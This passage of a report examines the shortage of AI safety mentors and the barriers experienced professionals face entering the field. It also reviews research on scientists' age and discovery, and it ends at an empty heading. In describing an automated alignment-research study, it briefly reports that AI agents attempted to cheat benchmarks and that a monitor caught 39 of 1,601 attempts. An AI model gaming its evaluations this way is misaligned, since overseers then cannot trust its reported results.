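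The formula gives a minimum because it ignores people who leave. If a share *d* of the field leaves each year, regardless of experience, the share with less than *t* years becomes 1 − ((1 − *d*)/(1 + *g*))^*t*. With 25% growth and 10% leaving, the share with under three years rises from 49% to 63%. The rise is smaller if most of those who leave are newcomers who quit after a year. Nobody seems to have measured who leaves.

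The formula also assumes steady growth, and it measures time in the field rather than skill. A machine-learning professor who took up safety work last year counts as a newcomer, even if she has supervised 20 PhD students.

### How many people a mentor can take

MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor and messages in between, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. One mentor, who works on the theory of trustworthy AI systems, holds a two-hour group meeting as well as an hour with each fellow. Another, who works on AI control, spends the hour going through the fellow's research log and usually answers questions within two days. Two or three hours a week is not unusual at the Alignment Research Center, a small theory nonprofit in Berkeley.

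Mentoring takes more time than the meetings alone. If a mentor spends an hour a week meeting each person, an hour reading their results and half an hour answering messages, four people take 10 hours, which leaves most of the week for the mentor's own research. Ten people take 25 hours, so the mentor has to either skim the results and catch mistakes later, or give up most of their own research and gradually lose touch with it. Group meetings save time only if the people in them work on similar problems.

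No study seems to have followed newcomers to see how long they take to become mentors. MATS wrote in 2024 that most people need years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully. Some are much faster. MATS reported that after its winter 2023–24 programme, mentors judged that 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from a safety team and that 16% could found a safety organisation within a year. Founders usually have to supervise people, so perhaps one in six of these fellows was nearly ready to mentor. But the mentors had trained these fellows themselves, and someone who can found an organisation may not run it well.

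The time it takes to become a mentor limits how fast the field can grow. Suppose everyone needs supervision for their first *T* years, and that the field can supervise *k* newcomers for each experienced person, averaged over all experienced people, including those who supervise nobody. A field that grows at rate *g* has (1 + *g*)^*T* − 1 newcomers for each experienced person. Setting this equal to *k* gives the fastest growth at which everyone still has a supervisor:

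*g* = (1 + *k*)^(1/*T*) − 1

| Years until someone can supervise | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 73% | 145% |
| 3 | 26% | 44% | 82% |
| 5 | 15% | 25% | 43% |

If half of experienced researchers supervise four people each, *k* is 2. With five years of training, the field can then grow by 25% a year, which is also Kidd's figure. Cutting training to three years would allow 44%, about as much as raising *k* from 2 to 5. So teaching people to supervise earlier could help as much as having each mentor take many more people, without reducing the attention each trainee gets.

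### Are mentors really scarce?

Mentors don't seem to be scarce at MATS. Its first full programme had 31 fellows and seven mentors, or 4.4 fellows per mentor, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. The ratio fell to 1.7 in summer 2025, with 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and to 1.2 in summer 2026, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS also turns mentors away. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, about twice as many as took part.

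Some mentors supervise more people than the ratios suggest, because projects can have several mentors, particularly in the large shared group that includes researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 fellows over the years. Also, not everyone who applies to mentor is senior.

MATS could clearly fill more places than it has. A mentor gets a full-time researcher for a few hours of work a week over 12 weeks, and MATS arranges the housing, the office and some of the day-to-day management. An employer who hires the same person has to pay and supervise them for years. Interviews with employers suggest that plenty of people are willing to mentor a fellow but too few are available to supervise permanent staff.

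### Hiring people who can work alone

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most worked on technical safety, so the findings on policy jobs are based on fewer interviews. He reports his overall impressions but not how many people held each view.

Many technical organisations reported that they had money to hire but nobody to supervise new staff, so they looked for people who could set their own direction and contribute almost immediately. Some of the larger organisations had spare supervisors but internal limits on headcount. The biggest AI companies usually assign the work of building safety measures into products to engineers they already employ. This work takes years of industry experience, and nobody can practise it outside the companies.

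Because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision, employers gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to the word of a trusted colleague who had, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to professors' recommendations, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

MATS's records offer some evidence that being known in the field helps. In its selection data, references from people at AI safety organisations were the kind most closely linked to success, though they only modestly predicted mentors' later ratings of fellows, and other parts of the application mostly accounted for that link (MATS). In a 2025 alumni survey with 123 respondents (MATS, 2026), 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Skill was the most common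 single answer, but the three answers about contacts and credentials together got 75 mentions. Alumni chose whether to respond, so successful ones are probably overrepresented.

Employers' preference for people they know can be reasonable, but it keeps supervisors scarce. Newcomers need to work with a trusted researcher to earn the reference that gets them a job, and trusted researchers have little time to supervise them. The preference also favours people who met the right researchers early, which is easier at a university with an active safety group or in a city such as Berkeley. Newcomers without those advantages depend on a fellowship to get the reference.

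Each organisation also has a reason to leave training to others. If it spends two years teaching a junior researcher, a richer organisation can then hire that person. But if every organisation hires only people who can already work independently, fewer people learn to do so.

### How well the 2024 predictions held up

MATS's earlier study, from 2024, tested the common claim in the field that a lack of research leadership was the main thing holding AI safety back, and found it "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim mostly applied to medium-sized organisations, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than research insight. Small organisations usually began with a founder who had plenty of ideas and wanted people to carry them out.

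One of the report's writers said in a comment that many interviewees had asked for roughly 50 more iterators to run experiments, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors to come up with new research directions. MATS therefore decided to favour iterators in its intake.

By late 2025, employers still mostly wanted iterators, and demand for amplifiers had grown, as nearly every organisation had expected in 2024. A majority of the technical organisations now expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more routine experiments. Teichman told a reader that MATS hadn't formally checked the 2024 report, but that he thought such predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change".

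That seems fair for the near term. For later years there was little to check, because the people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs. The change is awkward for training programmes, since a student who prepared in 2024 for the job employers most wanted to fill could graduate just as employers expected to need fewer people in it.

Both studies also asked only existing organisations what they needed, so they missed organisations that were never founded because nobody was able to lead them. One reader of the 2024 report compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a later review of the hiring evidence, also finds that senior researchers are scarce, but warns that much of the evidence comes from Kidd and MATS. MATS trains researchers, so its staff have an interest in the answer, even if they report it honestly.

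### What AI tools do to junior jobs

The people Teichman interviewed expected AI tools to make the shortage worse. Teams at some of the largest companies said their way of working had completely changed in three years and they were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own. Experienced engineers got more out of these agents because they noticed badly designed code and could tell the agent what to fix. Juniors more often accepted the code, which someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years.

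These are the impressions of managers, many of whom are presumably senior themselves. If they are right, the field could spend less time on supervision now but have fewer senior researchers later. According to MATS's 2024 report, iterators mature by running many experiments, discussing the results and gradually getting better at choosing the next one. An organisation that gives those experiments to AI agents will have fewer people to promote in five years.

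Anthropic has tested agents on one part of the work. In April 2026 it reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In August, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, to fix in small open models. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score on public benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

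For comparison, 28 people who had worked on technical safety for an average of 2.5 years were given up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's idea, though the $130 excludes the computing for training and the effort of building the system.

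Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, AI agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' methods closed 20% on average. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal, however. The comparison also favours the agents, because they could learn from each result while the researchers had to hand in an idea without seeing it tested, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better than their sample. They treat the result as evidence for dividing the work, with agents finding promising methods that people then refine.

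The experiment also doesn't show who gains most from agents, because it didn't compare beginners with veterans. It does show that finding a fix for a problem is becoming easy once someone has learned to measure it, and a fellowship project might involve this sort of task. People still chose the ten behaviours and the benchmarks, kept some tests hidden from the agents, and built a monitor that caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Work like that probably needs more experience than proposing a fix.

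### Could AI make juniors useful sooner?

The same results can support a more hopeful view of juniors. If experienced researchers' ideas gave the agents no advantage, a newcomer who can run the system might do as well on this kind of task as someone with years in the field. Chen and colleagues did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and a handful of people tested about 1,600 methods, too many to test by hand. Juniors might also learn faster if iterators develop judgment by seeing the results of many experiments, because a newcomer who directs agents can see 150 results in two days instead of over many months.

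Results are useful only to someone who has time to think about them. Each of the agents' 1,601 methods came with a short paper explaining it. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. A junior researcher who reads only the papers on the winning methods gets little practice at predicting which ideas will fail. One who never has to find a bug may not learn to recognise the bad code that worried the interviewees.

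Both views could be right about different work. Juniors with agents will probably do well where a good benchmark exists, but that is also the work agents are closest to doing alone. Experience should remain an advantage for longer on open-ended problems, where no score shows whether an idea was good. Researchers could settle some of this by giving new fellows and staff with five years in the field the same agents and an open-ended problem, then having outside researchers judge the results without knowing who produced them. Until then, it seems sensible for juniors to use agents heavily but also to run some experiments themselves, and to write down what they expect before they see each result.

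### What could be done about it

Research managers are the remedy with the clearest effect. At MATS, they meet most fellows and mentors every week, help with research strategy, solve practical problems and keep projects on schedule, so mentors can spend their time on judgments about the research itself. The 2024 report includes one writer's estimate that a manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more iterators and is responsible for about half of what the team produces. That would make a manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees, if the organisation couldn't have hired those iterators otherwise. In the model above, doubling *k* from 2 to 4 with five years of training would raise the sustainable growth rate from 25% to 38%.

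But research managers are hard to find. Zurek argues that good ones don't need to be great researchers, and that the field, unlike most organisations, gives researchers more status and pay than managers. Employers may also ask for too much. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team called management its most important open role, but struggled to fill it because it wanted people who had research or engineering experience, liked managing and were enthusiastic about the team's research programme. Google DeepMind has separated people managers from research leads, so that one person doesn't need every skill. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd called amplifiers the low-hanging fruit of field-building. The *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* has a new track for founders, field-builders and generalists.

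Longer fellowships would help employers judge candidates. Several told Teichman that three months is often too short to distinguish people who are independent from people who do well under close supervision. MATS's extensions of 6 to 12 months help, but they take up mentors' time. At an hour a week, a 12-week fellowship takes at least 12 hours of meetings, and a six-month extension adds about 26 more. A mentor could take two new fellows through the programme in that time. An extension is worth the mentor's time if it produces someone who can supervise others a year earlier, but not if it only delays a job offer.

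Some organisations wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. Organisations could use them to find people who are already good, but the trials wouldn't train anyone. They would also suit applicants who can easily take a month off work.

An easier option is for every mentor to fill in a standard evaluation when a fellowship ends, so that employers who don't know the mentor could at least compare fellows. Separate scores for research taste, speed, communication and independence would probably add less than they seem to. MATS mentors already rate fellows on four qualities, and a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in their ratings. Mentors who like a fellow tend to rate them higher on everything. Specific questions would probably be more useful, such as which decisions the fellow made without help and whether the mentor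 would hire them.

MATS could also train more mentors. It already has more people who want to mentor than it can use, and hundreds of its alumni now work in the field. Mentoring experience was one of the benefits that mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme named most often. A researcher in their second or third year could take one fellow, with an experienced co-mentor joining their meeting once a month. New mentors would be worse at first, which MATS partly tries to avoid through its selection of mentors. But if people started supervising after three years instead of five, the field could grow much faster without leaving newcomers unsupervised.

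None of this produces experienced managers quickly. According to MATS's 2024 report, people skills are common in the general workforce but scarce in AI safety, so the field could fill management jobs with people who learned to manage elsewhere. Some are already trying to join, and *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who have made a substantial effort to do so.

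## Why experienced professionals find it hard to move into the field

Those 18 professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, some for more than 30, in areas such as technology, law, government and healthcare. The 25 new interviews in 2026 also included seven people who lead AI safety organisations or help them recruit. Thirteen people described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had ever made.

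The interviewers found most of the professionals through their own earlier article, which argued that outsiders had no reliable way into the field and asked readers for their experiences. People who had entered the field easily had less reason to reply. The interviewers were also trying to enter AI safety, which they acknowledged as a source of bias, and they didn't separate people who had found work in the field from those still looking. The interviews can therefore show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

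### Signals that outsiders lack

Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening for values with questions that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes candidates had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. This is stronger evidence than a rejected candidate's complaint because the interviewees were describing their own side's practices. Students pick up these signals in campus groups without trying, while a hospital manager who has read about AI risk alone for two years may have none of them.

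Small nonprofits have good reason to want staff who care about preventing catastrophes. But an earlier round of eight conversations with organisations suggested that employers sometimes confuse caring about a problem with knowing how a community talks about it. Employers also disagreed about how much commitment to test for. Some put it first and expected new staff to learn the rest. Others thought that anyone willing to accept an AI safety salary had already shown commitment, so they focused on skill. Candidates can't easily tell which kind of employer they are dealing with, and one of the 18 had resorted to describing the same career in different ways to see what worked.

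Three organisations said they found outside credentials hard to interpret, and nine candidates didn't know which of their achievements would count. One person with about 15 years of experience in digital products met organisations that couldn't think of a way to use those skills. Another was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what. One recruiter had to screen people for "taste" and "judgment" without an agreed definition of either.

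Employers can also misjudge a background they think they understand. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, wrote on the EA Forum that several people had called former government staff too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The worker replied that public health staff often have to act on new problems with too little information and money, which seems similar to work in AI safety.

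Candidates without the usual signals are often told to write in public. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) describes a freelance web designer who received this advice repeatedly. By June 2026, after about six months of voluntary projects, a short course and conferences, the designer had some promising leads but no paid contract in the field. Someone who hires for such roles replied that candidates should instead show they can do the job they want, which usually doesn't involve writing. That is better advice, but hard to follow for a job like recruiting, where an outsider has few ways to demonstrate success.

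### Eight stages in eight months

One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate would expect a shorter process for a more senior job in another industry. Another spent weeks on applications and tests, then found that the final interviewer didn't know what they had submitted. Some trials involve several days in person, which is hard for anyone who has a job or children, or who needs a visa.

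Eight accounts mentioned interviewers who were still learning to assess the kind of work they were hiring for. Some were early in their careers, and some relied heavily on AI-generated questions. Such inexperience is hard to avoid when a research group hires its first head of operations, since the group may have no one who has done the job.

The number of applicants makes careful assessment harder. One organisation received 670 applications for a special projects post. Accounts of how long employers spend on each candidate range from 30 seconds to about five minutes. Reading all 670 applications would take less than six hours at the fastest rate and about 56 hours at the slowest. A reader in a hurry will probably look for familiar names, which puts people with unusual careers at a disadvantage.

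Many rejected candidates also never find out whether they lacked a skill, described it badly or applied at the wrong time, so seven interviewees wanted better feedback. At least one organisation has tried sending group feedback to everyone rejected at the same stage, which takes far less work than writing to each person.

### What employers worry about

One organisation found that candidates with strong operational résumés were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well because they set priorities, worked thoroughly and used their own judgment. Recruiters also receive CVs that match the advertisement suspiciously closely, and one recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed.

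Accounts differ on how many good candidates apply. One hiring manager could usually find at least 20 people in each round who seemed ready for the next stage. But people who run talent programmes reported in spring 2026 that non-research posts often drew hundreds of applications, with at most five from people who met the core requirements, which included knowledge of AI safety as well as general competence. The accounts may differ mainly because the hiring manager didn't insist on that knowledge.

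Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Suppose a bad hire loses an organisation *C* months of a good employee's work, counting the manager's time and the second search, and that five more months of searching would reduce the risk of a bad hire from 30% to 10%. Waiting saves an average of 0.2 × *C* months of work and loses five, so it is worthwhile only if *C* is more than 25. A bad director could easily do that much damage in an organisation of ten people (many safety groups are that size or smaller), but a bad programme coordinator on a six-month probation probably couldn't. Short timelines strengthen the case for hiring quickly, because they make a month of work now more valuable.

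Someone who had worked in financial services commented that employers there accept occasional bad hires and worry more about empty posts. Those employers have human resources departments and can cope with a mistake more easily, so AI safety organisations have some reason to be more careful. It's less clear that eight hiring stages are much more accurate than three.

One interviewee suggested copying the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment of writing, analysis and communication. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer, so organisations would have to trust a shared test. Operations would be the easiest place to start, since nearly all organisations in the earlier round relied on work tests for those jobs.

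### Where experience transfers

Experience transfers least to technical research, because few other careers teach people to run experiments on AI models. Software engineering is the main exception. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* advises strong software engineers that they could apply immediately for jobs contributing to empirical research, even without a background in machine learning, though having one helps.

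Operations jobs vary more in how open they are to outsiders. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations can usually hire outsiders for finance and legal work, but want people who know the field for managing programmes or recruiting. Employers looking for a head of operations often have to choose between juniors who are committed to the mission and experienced people who are less so. Some outsiders get in. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the notice for a panel discussion, calls the route in "largely informal". One of the panellists, a manager at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, previously worked in consulting, e-commerce and Singapore's civil service. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, someone who had been seeking a late-career move reports becoming operations director of MATS in June 2025.

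How hard the move is depends largely on how long a newcomer takes to understand the field. Several people in the earlier round thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most non-research jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgment takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and reported a large gain in efficiency. A former organiser of an AI safety group doubted that weeks were enough without a lot of mentoring, and worried that someone who didn't understand the field's competing strategies could never be promoted. Each view is plausible for some jobs. A new finance manager can do the accounts without a view on deceptive alignment, but someone choosing which research to fund needs one.

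In policy, a former official may already know how a law passes and whom to ask for help, which is hard to learn from reading. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites unpublished evidence of demand for experienced political operators and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. This demand is uncertain, because there is almost no recent public information about what policy organisations want. Policy jobs are also often tied to a particular city, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a specific degree.

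In field-building, for example, people easily overlook outside experience. Zurek wrote that almost no pools of experienced candidates existed outside the AI safety community, apart from effective altruism organisers. A reader replied that environmental, labour and religious movements have been doing this work for decades and employ tens of thousands of people. Zurek agreed that such people exist but said employers have no obvious place to look for them, partly because few have "fieldbuilder" in their job title.

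### Pay cuts, families and student calendars

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships suit people at the start of their careers, because established professionals would take a large pay cut with no promise of work afterwards. An engineer earning $150,000 a year who took a 12-week MATS place at the winter 2027 rate would lose about $15,000 in pay, not counting the value of the housing MATS provides. Three months without work afterwards would cost another $37,500.

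The Generator Residency, a new programme in Berkeley for people seeking non-research jobs, ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026, during the university vacation. Other programmes start in January or September, so scheduling is only part of the reason experienced professionals find it hard to move into the field.

One commenter on the proposal defended the difficulty of entry because it selects for committed people, but conceded that family obligations would stop some people however committed they were. Wealth also makes the difficulty a less reliable test of commitment, because a wealthy person can get through with moderate commitment while a parent with a mortgage may need far more. At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family, and seven had reached a point where continuing no longer seemed sustainable.

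### Is there an age preference?

There is no good evidence on whether the field prefers younger people. The interviewers didn't list age among the obstacles, though some of the professionals sensed reluctance to take on people with "highly established backgrounds". The closest thing to a stated preference is from an anonymous AI governance grantmaker, who told Zurek that "it's usually a better bet to hire a young person" and let them learn. The grantmaker argued that commitment and initiative don't depend on experience, and that experienced outsiders hadn't always worked out. This person had also started in grantmaking early in their career.

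In a discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, another grantmaker wrote that general roles often suit people straight out of university, while senior and specialist roles usually need several years' experience. That shows employers will hire young people, but it doesn't show that they reject older ones. Both comments are about grantmaking, which by one estimate employs only about 30 to 60 people in AI safety worldwide.

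Employers could disadvantage older candidates without meaning to, by favouring people who have done fellowships and attended community events, which are easier to fit in at 22. An organisation could check whether, among candidates with similar work-test scores, those who graduated longer ago were less likely to get an interview. This would miss people already rejected on their CVs, so the organisation would also need to give the test to some of them.

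### Grants and advice for career changers

BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* provide $20,000 to $200,000 for a full-time move into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million across 84 grants, an average of about $63,000, slightly more than the engineer in the example would lose. Applicants don't need a conventional background, but they need evidence of recent work towards the move, so most will have to start this work while they still have a job. Recipients can't keep even a part-time job once the grant begins. BlueDot doesn't seem to have published what its recipients went on to do.

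Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to people at any career stage. Its examples of possible applicants include a management consultant spending three months exploring new uses for their skills and a professor on a year's sabbatical. It also pays for graduate study, which BlueDot generally doesn't.

Coefficient Giving describes four past recipients. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft to take a master's degree in machine learning, and later joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law to AI governance research. Coefficient Giving selected these successes and doesn't give an overall success rate, and none of the four seems to have been as far into a career as the average interviewee. Three interviewees had received transition grants or paid fellowships, but one who had successfully moved into the field found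 the grants hard to understand from the outside.

Some recruiters approach experienced people directly. Praxis, a two-day event, invited champion debaters based on their competition results, introduced them to AI safety and helped those who were interested apply for jobs. The proposal for attracting experienced talent recommends doing the same for mathematicians, physicists and communications specialists. It is too early to say whether the debaters will stay in the field. One reader worried that they might be very good at persuading others to adopt the wrong strategy.

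80,000 Hours gives one-to-one career advice and also searches for candidates on behalf of employers. It paused the searches in January 2021, after early data suggested that they were less cost-effective than advising, but has since restarted them. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports in a recruitment notice that about half of the people eventually hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database. A larger database might therefore help, though the figure doesn't show how many of those people came from outside AI safety. There seem to be no separate results for mid-career clients.

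Its advisers have also told forum readers that the shortage of mentors is much less of a problem for people who enter through ordinary academic or software jobs than for those who rely on fellowships. They recommend trying the ordinary routes first, partly because the skills are useful elsewhere if a safety job never appears. This is good advice for a mid-career engineer, who can move to a machine-learning team, keep a full salary and apply for safety jobs later with more relevant experience. It works less well for anyone who expects powerful AI within two or three years, and it does little for the hospital manager, who already has years of ordinary work experience and needs an employer who can judge it.

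## What research on age and scientific discovery implies

The large body of data on when scientists make discoveries gives some support to the idea that newcomers help a field, and much less to the idea that the newcomers must be young. Almost none of this data comes from AI. One defence of AI safety's youth is that young people suit new fields, because people in their twenties have little invested in older ideas and may try things that experienced researchers would dismiss. Baten (2025) argues that, in science generally, a beginner's fresh ideas, freedom from orthodoxy and appetite for risk may outweigh what the beginner doesn't know.

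### The ages of Nobel laureates

Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, used biographies and historical records to work out how old each Nobel laureate in science was when they did their prize-winning work. Their data cover all 182 physics, 153 chemistry and 190 medicine laureates from 1900 to 2008. The table gives the average ages.

| Field | Whole period | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 |
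|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 37.2 | 36.9 | 50.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2 | 36.1 | 46.3 |
| Medicine | 39.9 | 37.6 | 45.0 |

Before 1905, about a fifth of Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine did their prize-winning work before they turned 30. By the end of the twentieth century, almost none did. Changes over time within each field explain about 12% of the variation in age, compared with about 2.5% for differences between the fields. Most of the variation is between individuals in the same field and period.

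Physics in the 1920s and 1930s is the best evidence for the claim about new fields. The share of laureates who did their prize-winning work by 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, and the share who did it by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934, as quantum mechanics was displacing classical physics. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exams at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, and at 23 he developed matrix mechanics, one of the first complete versions of quantum mechanics.

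Jones and Weinberg link this temporary drop in age to two changes. More of the prize-winning work was theoretical, and theorists were on average 4.4 years younger than other laureates when they did theirs. Physicists also had less old knowledge to master, as reflected in leading papers' tendency to cite more recent work. Physicists who were already working also began citing more recent work, so the change didn't come only from new arrivals.

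Even in this favourable case, people over 30 did more than two-thirds of the prize-winning work. Max Planck was 42 when his idea of energy quanta began the revolution in 1900.

Economics has a similar split between types of work. *Creative Careers* (Weinberg and Galenson, 2005) found that laureates who reasoned from abstract principles did their most important work earlier than those who accumulated knowledge from experience. The published version estimates that many of the economists in the sample peaked well before 30.

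### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones argues that laureates got older because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so it must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly and work in teams.

To test this, Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, used 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents don't give inventors' ages, so he searched a website of public birth records by name and postcode, and found a unique match for 56,281 of 224,152 inventors. The matched inventors weren't a random sample, but they showed the same trends in team size and specialisation as inventors overall.

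The age at which people first appeared on a patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch technical areas between inventions.

Jones measured the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields with deeper knowledge, teams were larger and inventors more specialized, but surprisingly, the average age of first-time inventors hardly differed. It was 29 in 31 of 36 categories, from furniture to nuclear technology. Jones counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which makes the averages more similar, but he reports the same result with other age limits.

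His model explains this through people's choice of career. If one field required five more years of study for the same income, fewer people would enter it until the rewards rose. People therefore study for about as long in every field, and those in fields with more to learn specialize more narrowly. If he is right, a new field with little to learn won't necessarily attract younger people, but each researcher should be able to understand more of it.

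*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) finds that great innovators have become much less productive when young without becoming more productive after middle age. People don't seem to make up for the years they lose at the start of a career, which is a good argument for early training.

### When a scientist's best paper arrives

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016), which separated scientists' ability from luck, also looked at the timing of their best work. It found that a scientist's most cited paper, counting citations ten years after publication, was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between, which the study calls the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire.

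Most scientists, though, publish their top paper in the first two decades of their careers. Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers while keeping the publication dates the same, and the shuffled careers had the same early peak. Scientists do their best work early or in mid-career because that is when they publish a lot. If someone writes ten papers in their first five years and 40 afterwards, there is a 20% chance that the best one is among the first ten.

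The rule has held up fairly well. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that it held in every sample except one, which lined up professors' careers by the year they received tenure. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) finds that Nobel laureates' prize-winning papers break the rule but their other top papers follow it. One likely reason is that the Nobel committees honour only living people, often decades after the discovery, which favours those who made it young. The ages in Jones and Weinberg's data may therefore be a little low.

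For funders, the rule suggests that age matters less than how many good projects a person is likely to complete, which depends partly on AI timelines. Sinatra and colleagues' model treats ability as constant, but they didn't test whether it stays the same when a researcher changes fields, as a mid-career recruit to AI safety would need it to.

### Who takes up new ideas

Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya looked for when words and short phrases first appeared in the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers, according to Physics Today's *Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas* (2015). They counted a paper as an early adopter if it used a term soon after the term appeared and the term later became popular. The most successful term, "polymerase chain reaction" (a method for copying DNA), was used more than 176,000 times.

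According to *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas, and papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were the most likely to do so. In biomedicine the first author usually does the work and the last author runs the laboratory, so this pairing is similar to that of a fellow and mentor in a fellowship.

BioEd Online reports that the very newest scientists were an exception to the pattern, and that the method measures people's willingness to use new ideas, which someone else may have proposed. The method also uses "career age", the number of years since a person's first publication, so a 45-year-old engineer who has never published would count as younger than a 26-year-old PhD student with two papers.

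In newer research that tries to measure originality, Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* in May 2026 that scientists produce less "disruptive" work as their careers go on. The University of Pittsburgh's news service, Pittwire (2026), adds that older scientists more often connect existing ideas in new ways, and that the average age of the papers they cite rises by about a month with each year they age.

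The result depends on the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three groups. Let *i* be the number that cite a paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only the references. The index is

*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

A paper scores 1 on the disruption index (*D*) if the later papers that cite it cite none of its references. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, show that a paper can score well with very few citations. If only three later papers are counted, and two cite the paper alone while the third also cites its references, *D* is 0.33.

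Larrègue and Gingras also reanalysed Cui and colleagues' figures for countries. Iraq came first, with 57.5% of its papers scoring above zero on the index, and Nigeria second, with 56%. China's share was 26.9%, although the average career age of researchers in all three countries was between 5.2 and 5.5 years. They suspect that the index reflects referencing habits, such as citing local papers in place of famous foreign ones. This is a serious objection, since younger scientists clearly cite differently but nobody has shown that they overturn more ideas.

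The 2025 preprint *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* reaches the milder conclusion that findings based on the index may mostly capture a property it calls generalization, and may provide little evidence about a scientist's capacity for foundational work. Even so, four alternative measures all declined with academic age when citations were counted over at least ten years.

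Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, asked whether the decline is the same for everyone. They used 49 million papers by 3 million scientists to measure how quickly each person entered new fields. The number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly as *N*^β, where *N* is the number of papers they have published, so a higher β means a broader career. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, has a β of 0.72, while the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23. After 50 papers, Simon's β corresponds to about 17 fields and Abbiendi's to two or three.

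Among 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, disruptive work became rarer with career age in every group. The quarter of scientists with the broadest research published less, but they were about as likely to produce disruptive work late in their careers as the narrowest quarter were at the start. Lin and colleagues think people who keep changing fields stay less attached to what they learned in training.

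The study isn't an independent check, because it uses the same disputed index and because Lin and another of its researchers co-wrote earlier work on ageing with Cui. If its findings are correct, a physicist who moves into AI safety at 45 may have some of the advantages that people attribute to youth.

Patents also differ in style with the inventor's age. In a study of more than 3.6 million American patents described in Bencks's *The Age of Invention*, younger inventors' patents were more forward-looking, while older inventors more often found novel uses for past inventions. AI safety may need a lot of work that reuses older ideas if methods from aviation or computer security turn out to apply to AI.

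### What happens when a star dies

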